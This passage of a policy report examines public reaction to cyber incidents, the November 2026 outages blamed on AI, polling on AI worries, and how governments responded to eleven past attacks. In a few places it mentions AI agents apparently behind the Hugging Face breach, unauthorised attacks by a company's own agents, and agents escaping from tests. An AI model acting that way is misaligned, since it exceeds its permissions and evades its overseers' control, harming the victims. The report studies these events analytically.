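The comparison counts against the idea that attention simply follows harm, since the much larger Mexican breaches received less attention. Researchers could separate the other explanations with an experiment that describes the same break-in to all participants but randomly varies who announces it, whether a person ordered it, and whether the victim is American.

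### Blaming AI for the November outages

In the week of 12 November 2026, people reacted strongly to a series of failures that may have had little to do with AI. The main ones were:

- **Microsoft, 12 November:** Email and other services failed worldwide for nearly 24 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity. It ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents.
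- **Air travel, 13 November:** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000. According to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), investigators focused on a contractor's installation of a router, which overloaded a communications system.
- **JPMorgan Chase, 16 November:** Customers had trouble with payments and online banking for hours. The bank blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release that day.
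- **National Security Agency, 17 November:** A classified internal network failed during what the agency called routine maintenance.

On the evening of 16 November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on Fox News that the failures had a different cause, AI. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". He was relaying the theory of a contact in the technology industry whom he refused to name. The contact thought programs able to write and repair their own code were setting off changes that older systems couldn't handle. Mullin gave no technical evidence and did not identify any such program. He also said he was 98% certain the failures were not a cyberattack.

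Two days later, Mullin and other senior officials testified to Congress. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, describing "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

People who wanted to blame AI could point to an AI tool for planning air routes that the FAA had begun using a few days before the flights stopped. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the tool had brought down the FAA's old systems. Outlook India reports that the tool was not involved.

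Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. Companies have reasons to hide embarrassing mistakes, and the FAA's investigators had not yet established why the installation caused an overload. But an incomplete explanation isn't evidence that AI was involved. On 2 December, MeriTalk reported, the transportation secretary was still blaming a badly configured router.

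A more plausible theory is that AI contributed to the outages indirectly. AI models find vulnerabilities faster than people do, organisations rush to install patches, and the patches cause failures. Senator Mark Warner proposed this in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*. Clayton also told Congress that the rate of patching was rising. Head Topics' *US Officials*, a summary on a news aggregator, says that bank executives and NSA officials privately gave lawmakers the same explanation. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, a commentary from a libertarian research institute, accepts this explanation for the banks and the NSA but argues that AI may have prevented something worse by finding the flaws.

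This theory is compatible with the bank's public statement, because the faulty software release could have been a rushed patch. It fits the FAA's router and Microsoft's July bug less well. A single AI-related cause for all the failures therefore looks unlikely, but AI may have contributed to some of them.

People who hear "AI" can therefore wrongly imagine a rogue system or an attack, while people who hear "not a cyberattack" can wrongly conclude that AI had nothing to do with it. The polls suggest that the first mistake was common. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, published on 24 November, found that 46% of those surveyed thought the failures were no coincidence. Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* describes these respondents as believing that the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, which officials had spent a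 week denying.

A made-up example shows how easily false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose AI contributes materially to 10 of 100 major outages. The public blames AI for 80% of those 10 and for 30% of the other 90. People then blame AI for 35 outages, 27 of them wrongly, and miss 2 to which AI did contribute.

A false alarm, such as when officials blame AI for an incident and investigators then find a faulty router, gives people a reason to doubt the next warning. If officials instead miss a real warning, the government may fix the router and ignore a failure in how a company supervises its AI. Investigators can help with both problems, but they often need months, and the opportunity to change policy may pass before they finish.

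A false alarm could still change policy, since politicians respond to what voters believe. Moira Bergin, a Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, told a panel in December that the outages had left members feeling that "whatever the cause … we must fix this". She described two remedies, reversing cuts to federal agencies and hiring more cybersecurity staff. Those might be good ideas, but in Birkland's terms Congress would learn from the outages only if it also worked out what caused them.

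### Survey experiments on cyberattacks

Experiments give better evidence than polls about whether an attack changes people's views, because researchers can compare people who saw the same news except for the attack. Snider, Shandler and colleagues ran one with 1,022 participants in Israel (*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, 2021). Some watched simulated television reports of a cyberattack on national infrastructure, and the attack killed people in one version but not in another.

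Participants who saw an attack felt more threatened, and people who felt more threatened supported strict cybersecurity rules more strongly. The deadly attack mainly raised support for requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while the non-deadly attack mainly raised support for greater government oversight of cybersecurity.

This suggests that a cyberattack could increase support for regulation, but the rules in question were about cybersecurity, not AI. The researchers measured opinions soon after people watched the reports, so the results don't show how long the change would last.

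Attacks can also lead people to want revenge. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed television reports of attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks with comparable effects.

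Together, these results suggest that the public would be more likely to support retaliation if an attack caused deaths and had an identifiable enemy behind it. An attack by a foreign state using AI might therefore do less to turn people against AI than an unauthorised attack by a company's own AI agents, even if the state's attack did much more harm. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied whether AI was involved.

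### Polls before and after July 2026

Americans were already becoming more worried about AI before the Hugging Face breach. In March 2026, 55% said in a Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was up 11 points from April 2025. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% had little or no trust in AI.

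A YouGov poll taken on 25–27 July, less than a week after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, including majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (65%) and Republicans (56%) (YouGov, 2026). By early October, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and AI executives were calling for slower development. In an AP-NORC poll published that month, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026).

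These polls don't show that the breach changed opinion. The 63% figure has no earlier result to compare it with, and the Quinnipiac increase came months before the breach. The October result is almost the same as July's, although differences between the pollsters' methods could hide a small change. YouGov's margin of error was about 3.3 points, so even two polls of that size using the same methods would need to differ by nearly 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

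A potentially better comparison is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked more than 1,300 Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March, and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about its agents, so the survey can't measure the reaction to the breach, but it could provide a good baseline for a later survey.

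Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has declined only slightly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust them "some" or "a lot", down from 31% in 2025. Trust is still higher than in 2023 and 2024, before most of the incidents in this report.

National polls may also be the wrong way to identify a warning shot. Kokotajlo's definition concerns governments and AI researchers, and a few hundred of them could change their minds without affecting a national poll. A large majority can also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast without caring enough to vote on the issue.

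### Habituation

The supporters of a halt doubt that a cyberattack would seem sudden or unexpected, mainly because people may get used to smaller incidents if they keep happening. Claims of a historic first have already become routine. Anthropic announced one in November 2025, Sysdig in July 2026 and Google in November 2026, each for a somewhat more autonomous attack. A reader who vaguely remembers the earlier announcements could easily miss the increase in autonomy.

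Research on the weather shows how this might work. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 2 billion Twitter posts in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*. People posted less about unusual temperatures after several years of similar weather, and they seemed to base their idea of normal on roughly the previous two to eight years. But the temperatures still made their posts more negative.

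People can blame someone for a cyberattack but not for the weather, so their response to cyberattacks may not follow the same pattern. If it did, the political response to each new attack would weaken even as victims kept losing money and data, and attacks would be less likely to serve as warnings about AI. This may already have happened with data breaches.

Several incidents close together can seem like a crisis, while the same number spread over several years may come to seem normal. The four November failures would probably have attracted less attention if they had happened months apart. Because they came close together, people panic-bought food, water and generators. Soon afterwards, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% of respondents were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27% who were very worried. Anthropic's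 disclosures similarly made the Hugging Face breach look like part of a pattern.

Habituation also depends on the kind of harm. A steady series of thefts could make people less interested in AI-enabled crime, but someone who ignores their eleventh letter about stolen passwords could still be shocked by a week without electricity. The effect is less clear for loss of control. If companies regularly report that agents have escaped from tests and done little damage, people may conclude that escapes are harmless, even though the agents involved will be more capable each time.

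## What did governments do after earlier cyber incidents?

This section covers what governments did after 11 earlier cyber incidents, whereas polls and experiments record what people say after an attack. The incidents include spying, theft, sabotage and extortion, and AI played no known part in them. Some led to little regulation, and they are included because a list of only the attacks that produced new laws could not show how often attacks do so.

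In the table, a binding rule is a law, regulation or order that requires companies or government agencies to protect their systems or report attacks. Laws that only punish hackers don't count. The time runs from when the public learned of the incident or, for the 2008 military breach, from when the Pentagon discovered it.

| Incident | Harm | Visible to ordinary people? | Early official step | First major binding rule | Time | Prepared beforehand? |
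|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Up to 6,000 computers infected | Little | Emergency response team, December 1988 | None | – | – |
| Estonia, April 2007 | Bank, news and government websites disrupted for about three weeks | Very | National strategy, May 2008 | Duties for providers of vital services, June 2009 | 26 months | Unclear |
| US military networks, October 2008 | Spying software on classified networks | No | Ban on USB drives, November 2008 | The same ban | About a month | No sign of it |
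| US personnel office, June 2015 | Records of about 22 million people stolen | Partly | 30-day security drive, June 2015 | Security law for federal agencies, December 2015 | 6 months | Partly |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 and December 2016 | About 230,000 customers without power for hours, then a shorter blackout in Kyiv | Very, in Ukraine | National strategy, March 2016 | Cybersecurity law, October 2017 | 21 months from the first attack | Yes |
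| WannaCry, May 2017 | About 230,000 computers infected, hospital appointments cancelled | Very | Emergency government meetings, May 2017 | UK rules for essential services, April 2018 | 11 months | Yes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies halted in Ukraine and abroad | Very, in Ukraine | Police seizure of servers that had spread it, July 2017 | Ukraine's cybersecurity law, October 2017 | 3 months | Yes |
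| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Spies inside US agencies and companies | Hardly | Emergency order to federal agencies | The same order | Same day | The power existed |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel shortages in the eastern United States | Very | Emergency declaration, 9 May | Pipeline directive, 26 May | 18 days | The power existed |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Medical payments disrupted for weeks, data of about 190 million people stolen | Very | Emergency payment relief, March 2024 | None within a year | – | An update was planned |
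| Salt Typhoon, autumn 2024 | Spies inside at least nine US telecoms companies | Hardly | FBI and cybersecurity agency statement, October 2024 | Telecoms security ruling, January 2025 | About 3 months | It relied on a 1994 law |

### New organisations after the early incidents

The Morris worm, written by graduate student Robert Morris, spread through the early internet on 2 November 1988. It infected up to 6,000 computers but did no permanent damage, and their owners had cleared most within two days, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. On 14 November, a team of senior defence officials met to assess the attack, according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988).

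The main result of the Morris worm was a new Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded the internet's forerunner, announced it in December 1988 (DARPA, 1988). Before that, an informal network of internet users had dealt with the worm, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams*. The new team gave researchers a place to get help, but it had no power to make anyone secure a computer.

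Seven months after the Morris worm, GAO found that still nobody was in charge of internet security. It also criticised weak security at some sites and problems distributing software fixes. It recommended another coordinating body, an interagency group that the president's science adviser would help set up. GAO also warned that prosecutors might struggle because no federal statute specifically made releasing such a program a crime. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris in 1990 under a 1986 computer fraud law. In 1994 Congress extended that law to cover damaging code more clearly, but the change did not require computer owners to protect their machines.

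In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic and knocked them offline, in a country that already did most of its banking online. In May 2008, Estonia adopted a national cybersecurity strategy, and seven NATO members founded a cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. Estonia had first proposed the centre in 2004, so the attacks helped an existing plan win support. In June 2009, parliament passed an Emergency Act that required providers of vital services, such as electricity, to assess risks and plan how to keep those services running.

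In 2008, an infected USB drive brought spying software into US military networks, including classified ones. The Pentagon banned USB drives within weeks, and in June 2009 the defence secretary ordered the creation of US Cyber Command. The deputy defence secretary did not publicly describe the breach until August 2010. The Pentagon could act without public pressure because it was the victim and also set the rules.

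### Laws that were already in draft

After hackers cut off power in western Ukraine in December 2015, the government adopted a cybersecurity strategy in March 2016 and set up a national coordination centre that June. Hackers caused a shorter blackout in Kyiv in December 2016, and NotPetya struck in June 2017. Parliament passed a general cybersecurity law on 5 October 2017.

That law came 21 months after the first blackout, 10 months after the second and three months after NotPetya, and any of these could be called its response time. Members of parliament had introduced the bill in June 2015, before all three attacks. The attacks may well have helped it pass, but the dates can't show which one mattered most, or whether it would have passed anyway.

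The US Office of Personnel Management announced on 4 June 2015 that hackers had taken data on about 4 million current and former federal employees. On 12 June the White House launched a 30-day effort to fix urgent flaws and improve login security at federal agencies. In July the personnel office disclosed a second theft of records from background checks, including information on people's relatives, finances and mental health.

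In December 2015, President Obama signed the Cybersecurity Act, which required civilian agencies to use intrusion detection, encryption and stronger logins. Senators had introduced these requirements in July in response to the theft. The act's best-known part had little to do with the theft. It protected companies that share information about attacks with the government, and the Senate had considered a version of it in 2014.

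Dates alone can be misleading about whether an incident led to new rules. The United Kingdom adopted security and reporting rules for essential services, including health care, 11 months after WannaCry disrupted English hospitals in May 2017. It had to adopt such rules regardless of WannaCry, because it was still an EU member and a directive adopted in July 2016 required member states to put them into national law by May 2018.

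President Trump's executive order on the cybersecurity of federal networks and critical infrastructure was nearly a second false example. He signed it on 11 May 2017, the day before WannaCry began. If he had signed it a week later, it would have looked like a very fast response to the attack.

### SolarWinds and the order of 12 May 2021

Russian spies put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion software, which organisations use to manage their networks. The operation became public on 13 December 2020, and that day the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software. CISA could act at once because Congress had created the power to issue such emergency orders in a 2015 act, passed after the breach of the federal personnel office.

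A broader response took longer. On 18 February 2021, 78 days before the Colonial attack, *White House to Issue Executive Order in Response to SolarWinds Cyber Incident* (Edwards, 2021) reported that an order was coming. According to MeriTalk, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser responsible for cybersecurity, later said that work on it had begun within two or three weeks of President Biden taking office.

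Biden signed the executive order on 12 May 2021, while drivers were still queuing for petrol because of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), a reporter assumed that nothing in the order came from the pipeline attack and asked to be corrected if that was wrong. A senior official replied that the administration had been working on the order since "week two of the administration" and that the same weaknesses had caused all the recent incidents. The official did not name any provision added because of Colonial.

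The order's contents fit SolarWinds much better. The Record's *How Biden's new executive order plans to prevent another SolarWinds attack* lists its main measures:

- Federal agencies had 180 days to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- The government would set security standards for the software it buys.
- Technology companies that serve the government would have to share information about breaches.
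- A new Cyber Safety Review Board would study major incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board studies plane crashes.

Most of the executive order did not apply to Colonial, a private company that moves fuel. The White House hoped to influence such companies indirectly, expecting software makers to improve their products for the government and then sell the same products to everyone else. Two days before the signing, the Washington Examiner's *Concerns mount over Biden's new cybersecurity executive order following Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021) cited a New York Times report that some people involved in the drafting doubted the order would prevent an attack like the one on the pipeline.

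Several accounts still credit Colonial with the order. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *2021 Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* describes the attack as leading to the order. *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*, a legal survey, lists the order among the responses but notes that officials first drafted it after an earlier incident. The shutdown brought the order more attention and may have affected when Biden signed it, but the administration had already spent about three months writing it.

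### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial found ransomware in its office computers on 7 May 2021 and shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain the attack. The pipeline carried 45% of the East Coast's fuel, according to the Potomac Institute's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack Sparks Executive Action*. Colonial paid a ransom worth about $4.4 million the same day, but the pipeline did not restart until 12 May. S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021) reports that by then the stoppage had caused price rises, panic buying and regional shortages.

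The government first dealt with the shortage. On 9 May, the Department of Transportation relaxed limits on lorry drivers' hours so that they could transport more fuel.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, issued the first new security rule. Congress had authorised TSA to regulate pipeline security in 2007, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines for 14 years. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* describes repeated calls before the attack for mandatory standards.

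TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 26 May, 19 days after the attack. Accounts give different dates because TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021) appeared on 27 May and the directive took effect on 28 May. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), it required the owners and operators of critical pipelines to:

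1. Report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours.
2. Appoint a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any time.
3. Assess their own security, identify gaps and plan how to fix them.

These duties mostly gave the government information. A second directive, issued on 19 July, 73 days after the attack, was the first to require pipeline companies to adopt specific protections against ransomware and other threats. It also required them to prepare a response plan and have a third party review their security each year.

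TSA could move this quickly because the law lets it issue emergency directives without seeking public comment. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, and the board ratified both. The Colonial Pipeline attack is good evidence that a visible attack can make an agency use a power it has long neglected, because DHS called the first directive a response to the attack and both directives covered the industry that had been hit.

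### The incident-reporting law of March 2022

Even after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress took ten months to pass a law requiring companies in other critical industries to report attacks. Colonial had not shared information about the breach with CISA by 11 May, according to a reporter on the White House call. Other companies could also choose not to report attacks, since most reporting laws covered only stolen personal data or particular industries.

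In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers, officials and business leaders set up by Congress, had already criticised the lack of a general requirement to report cyber incidents. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Incident Reporting Act of 2021* (2022) quotes the commission in its case for the bill. It also cites the series of attacks that lawmakers were reacting to: Colonial, SolarWinds, an attempt to poison a Florida town's water supply, and attacks on a meat company and a grain cooperative.

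The House passed one version of a cyber incident reporting bill in September 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, introduced another on 28 September. Their committee approved it on 6 October after arguing over how many organisations should have to report ransom payments. A proposal to limit that duty to critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments failed on a 7–7 tie.

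In December, negotiators removed the attack-reporting requirement from the final defence bill without explanation. Democrats blamed Republican leaders in the Senate, Federal News Network reported. Biden signed the bill on 27 December, according to CSIS's *Cybersecurity in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and American officials warned of Russian cyberattacks. On 1 March, the Senate passed without opposition a package that included incident reporting. Congress then added the reporting requirements to a large spending bill, which it passed on 10 March (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Congress Passes Cyber Incident and Ransom Payment Reporting Requirement*). Biden signed it on 15 March, 312 days after the pipeline attack and 19 days after the invasion began.

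Experts quoted in E&E News' *How the Colonial pipeline hack galvanized a nation at risk* thought the attack had probably ensured the law's passage. The attack may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough, since the same idea failed seven months later. The invasion could have supplied the final push, although lawmakers had already settled many of their differences by then. Without one of these events, the law might have passed later or not at all, but we can't know.

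The law generally gives companies 72 hours to report a serious attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These requirements did not take effect immediately, because Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report and what counts as serious. CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a legal briefing. Even if CISA had met every deadline, companies might not have had to report until more than four years after the Colonial attack.

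### Change Healthcare and Salt Typhoon

Change Healthcare processes payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When ransomware disabled it in February 2024, some patients could not use their insurance to buy medicine, and doctors went unpaid for weeks. The health department helped doctors get emergency payments in March and opened an investigation into the company.

In December 2023, two months before the attack on Change Healthcare, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to update its security rules for health data. It did not propose stronger rules until December 2024, and it had adopted none by the first anniversary of the attack. New York State adopted new security rules for hospitals in October 2024, but it had proposed them in 2023, before the attack.

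Pipelines got a new rule in less than three weeks, while hospitals went without a new federal one for a year. The reason was probably procedure rather than visibility, since both attacks disrupted everyday life. Both agencies had the authority to regulate, but TSA had an emergency power that let it skip public comment, whereas the health department had to publish a proposal, then collect and consider comments. The health rules would also have covered far more organisations, many of them small and already short of money.

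Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who broke into American telecoms companies, collected call records, and listened to some calls by senior political figures. News of the campaign spread in the autumn of 2024, though few people outside government noticed it. In January 2025, days before a new president took office, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required telecoms companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. Because the commission was reinterpreting an existing law, it did not have to wait for Congress.

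SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon both led to binding measures within about three months, although neither disrupted ordinary people's lives. Officials could see the danger because spies had targeted them or their agencies. An attack can therefore lead to action without frightening the public, if it frightens people who already have the power to act. Their alarm matters less for proposals that need new legislation.

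### The European Union's timetable

The EU adopted many of its cybersecurity laws on a schedule that had little to do with particular attacks.

| Law | Main requirement | Proposed | Adopted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Network and Information Security Directive (NIS) | Essential services must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents | February 2013 | July 2016 | 41 months |
| Cybersecurity Act | Permanent EU cybersecurity agency and a system for certifying products | September 2017 | April 2019 | 19 months |
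| Second directive (NIS2) | Stricter duties for many more organisations | December 2020 | December 2022 | 24 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices must build in security and fix flaws | September 2022 | October 2024 | 25 months |

The EU adopted the NIS directive, which required essential services to report serious incidents, almost six years before Congress passed its reporting law. Member states had until May 2018 to write the requirement into national law. The EU acted without having had an attack comparable to the one on Colonial Pipeline. The directive also required the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to review it by May 2021, and that review led to NIS2.

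The Commission proposed NIS2 on 16 December 2020, three days after SolarWinds became public, but SolarWinds did not cause the proposal. The Commission had already consulted the public on it that summer.

The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks influenced EU policy. The Commission cited them when it presented its 2017 cybersecurity plans, which included the Cybersecurity Act. However, the EU needed a new law on its cybersecurity agency in any case, because the agency's legal mandate was due to expire in 2020. In July 2020, three years after those two attacks, the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, on people and organisations linked to WannaCry, NotPetya and other operations.

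One explanation for the contrast is that a crisis matters more where ordinary lawmaking has stalled. In the US, a broad bill on critical infrastructure security failed in the Senate in 2012, when opponents, including business groups, objected to regulation. In the EU, the Commission can keep a proposal moving for years, and review clauses put old laws back on the agenda. The US and EU also differ in their courts, industries and legal powers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having a timetable.

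### Research on cyber incidents and policy change

Political scientists have tested similar ideas using punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policies stay much the same for long periods and then change a great deal in short bursts. The theory doesn't imply that every shock causes a burst. Governments may force even a dramatic event into their existing categories and carry on as before.

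Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. Chinese policy documents from 1994 to 2019 show long periods of little change interrupted by major events. Lithuania began to treat cybersecurity as a national security issue after Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014, but didn't change its policy substantially until 2017–2018, after an election created an opening. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was a much larger shock, yet it led only to operational changes in Lithuanian cyber policy, perhaps because the earlier reforms had left less to change.

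*Cybersecurity Policy, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory, and the Biden Administration* (2022), a preprint, extends earlier work which found that Trump administration officials adopted a more offensive posture but still interpreted threats through existing categories. That finding fits the history of the 2021 order, which officials assembled largely from measures that specialists had recommended for years.

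Attacks may also spread policies between allies. Sukma proposes in *Punctuated Diffusion* that major cyber operations by China sped up the adoption of security policies across the United States, Japan, India and Australia between 2015 and 2025. This is plausible but hard to prove, because allies copy one another's policies in years without major attacks too.

### Agencies, reporting duties and sector rules

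After the 11 incidents, governments mostly took a few types of measures. They created organisations such as the emergency response team of 1988, US Cyber Command and Ukraine's coordination centre. They required operators to report attacks. They also set security rules for their own agencies or for single sectors, such as pipelines and telecoms.

None of the incidents was followed by a general law making software companies pay for the harm their insecure products cause. On the White House call in May 2021, the official complained that companies "build, sell, and maybe patch later", and that victims, including schools and hospitals, bore the cost. That is close to the standard argument for liability. But the president can't create general liability by executive order, so the administration used the government's power as a customer instead.

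Narrower measures are also politically easier. A new agency imposes few costs on companies, and a reporting duty is cheaper than replacing old equipment. Rules for a single sector let lawmakers respond clearly to the attack in the news and affect fewer companies that might oppose them. General liability would affect nearly every software company, including many that had nothing to do with the attack.

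The EU extended liability to software in October 2024, when it revised its directive on defective products. This is the main example of software liability. People can now seek compensation from a manufacturer if a product's poor security causes them certain kinds of harm, such as injury or the loss of personal data. The Commission had proposed the change two years earlier as part of a wider update of a 1985 law, and no single cyberattack prompted it.

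### How far the cases support these patterns

The best-supported pattern is that governments act fastest when an official already has the power to act. Three of the four quickest responses, those to the 2008 military breach, SolarWinds and Colonial, were orders under existing authority. The fourth was a law Ukraine passed after NotPetya, which its parliament had already been considering for two years. The response to Salt Typhoon, a ruling under an existing law, took only slightly longer.

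Showing that incidents make regulation more likely is much harder. A major binding rule followed seven of the 11 incidents within a year, but governments also adopt cybersecurity rules in years without major incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a government adopts one every 18 months on average, at random times. The chance of at least one new rule in the year after any given date would be 1 − e^(−12/18), or about 49%. With 11 independent incidents, the chance that a new rule would follow seven or more of them within a year would be roughly 25%, even if no attack had any effect.

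The contents of a measure are therefore better evidence than its date of whether an incident caused it. CISA's emergency order named the SolarWinds software, and the DHS notice about the pipeline directives named Colonial. The Pentagon banned the kind of device that had carried the spying software. In these three cases, the incident clearly caused the rule. By contrast, EU law required the UK's rules after WannaCry anyway. Most of the remaining cases fall in between, because the attack probably helped a proposal that was already under way.

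The sample has other weaknesses. Seven of the 11 victims were American, and one Ukrainian law accounts for two rows of the table. SolarWinds and Colonial happened five months apart, so the U.S. government was responding to both at once. These incidents are also famous, partly because governments reacted to them. Including Morris and Change Healthcare helps but doesn't correct for the many costly attacks that officials ignored and most people have forgotten.

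A better study would list every attack above a set level of harm in several countries before looking at what their governments did. It would then compare the year after each attack with similar years without a major attack, and check when officials first drafted each measure. Biden signed his order five days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but officials had begun drafting it earlier, so a study that ignored drafting dates would wrongly count the whole order as a response to that attack.

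## Did those responses improve security, and did they last?

Adopting a rule does not by itself make any computer harder to attack. Anyone judging a response to a cyber incident has to check three outcomes:

1. The government adopts a rule.
2. Organisations comply with it.
3. Attacks succeed less often or do less damage.

Public records show whether a government adopted a rule, and auditors can check compliance, at least in public bodies. It is much harder to find out whether attacks became rarer or less harmful.

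### Why the effect on attacks is hard to measure

Many victims never report attacks, so the official count can rise while the true number falls. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 serious attacks a year and report 20% of them, or 200. A new law then raises the reporting rate to 60%, while better security cuts attacks to 700. The official count more than doubles, to 420, although attacks have fallen by 30%.

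Attackers also change what they do. If a new defence stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, but AI lets attackers make twice as many, the number of successful attacks stays the same even though the defence has prevented a lot of harm.

The worst attacks are rare, which makes a quiet period hard to interpret. Suppose an attack as disruptive as the one on Colonial Pipeline hits American pipelines once a decade on average. Even if the directives issued after Colonial Pipeline achieved nothing, there would be a 61% chance of going five years without another such attack. National rules also tend to cover a whole industry at once, which leaves no similar companies outside the rules for comparison.

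Size limits in a rule can help with that last problem. The rule that implements the 2022 US incident-reporting law will probably exempt most small businesses in critical industries, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a legal briefing. Researchers could compare companies just above the size limit with companies just below it, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. They would need internet scans for unpatched machines, or other data that doesn't depend on companies' own reports, because only the larger companies will have to report.

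### Patching after WannaCry

English hospitals had years of warning before WannaCry disrupted them in May 2017. According to the National Audit Office (2017), the government wrote to hospital trusts in 2014 that they needed to move off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. In March and April 2017, the health service's technology body told organisations to install the patch that would protect them from WannaCry. But the health department had no formal way to check whether they complied, and inspectors had visited only 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack.

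No NHS trust had passed the cyber security assessment by 2018, according to ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*. By then the department had set aside nearly £200 million for improvements up to 2020. The test was pass-or-fail, so a trust that had fixed nine problems out of ten would still have failed. The result therefore shows that trusts fell short of the standard, but not whether they had become safer since the attack.

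Many computers elsewhere also remained exposed. Soon after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, users of a free tool scanned 8 million internet addresses in 12 days. They found 60,000 Windows machines without the patch, according to International Business Times' *EternalBlue Exploit*. That is less than 1% of the addresses, but not necessarily of the Windows machines, because an address need not lead to one. People who chose to run the scan were probably also more careful than average.

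A year after WannaCry, a researcher at Juniper Networks told SecurityWeek that about 2.3 million devices still exposed the old file-sharing system the worm had used to spread. *Ransomware* (2022), a study of such attacks on Windows networks, cites a count of over one million computers with the same system switched on in May 2019. The decline is encouraging but only approximate, since the numbers come from different scans. Both counts may also include patched computers that still run the old system.

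The remaining machines caused damage. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry infected more than 10,000 computers at TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, after someone connected a new device that already carried it. TSMC had cut its internal network off from the internet for safety, but this also kept the worm from reaching the web address that served as its kill switch.

Slow patching was common well beyond hospitals. Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues (2019), in *Mind Your Own Business*, tracked vulnerabilities in companies over time and found that companies patched faster than consumers did. Cyberwatching.eu's slides, *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, compare industries.

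| Industry | Days to patch half of machines | Days to patch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer finance | 52 | 152 |
| Communications equipment | 53 | 152 |
| Diversified financial services | 56 | 164 |
| General retail | 61 | 193 |
| Construction materials | 66 | 187 |
| Gas utilities | 68 | 197 |

Microsoft released its patch about two months before WannaCry struck. At these patching speeds, only about half of a typical company's machines would have had it in time. Servers would probably have done worse, because *Mind Your Own Business* reports that companies patch server software much less well than the programs on employees' computers.

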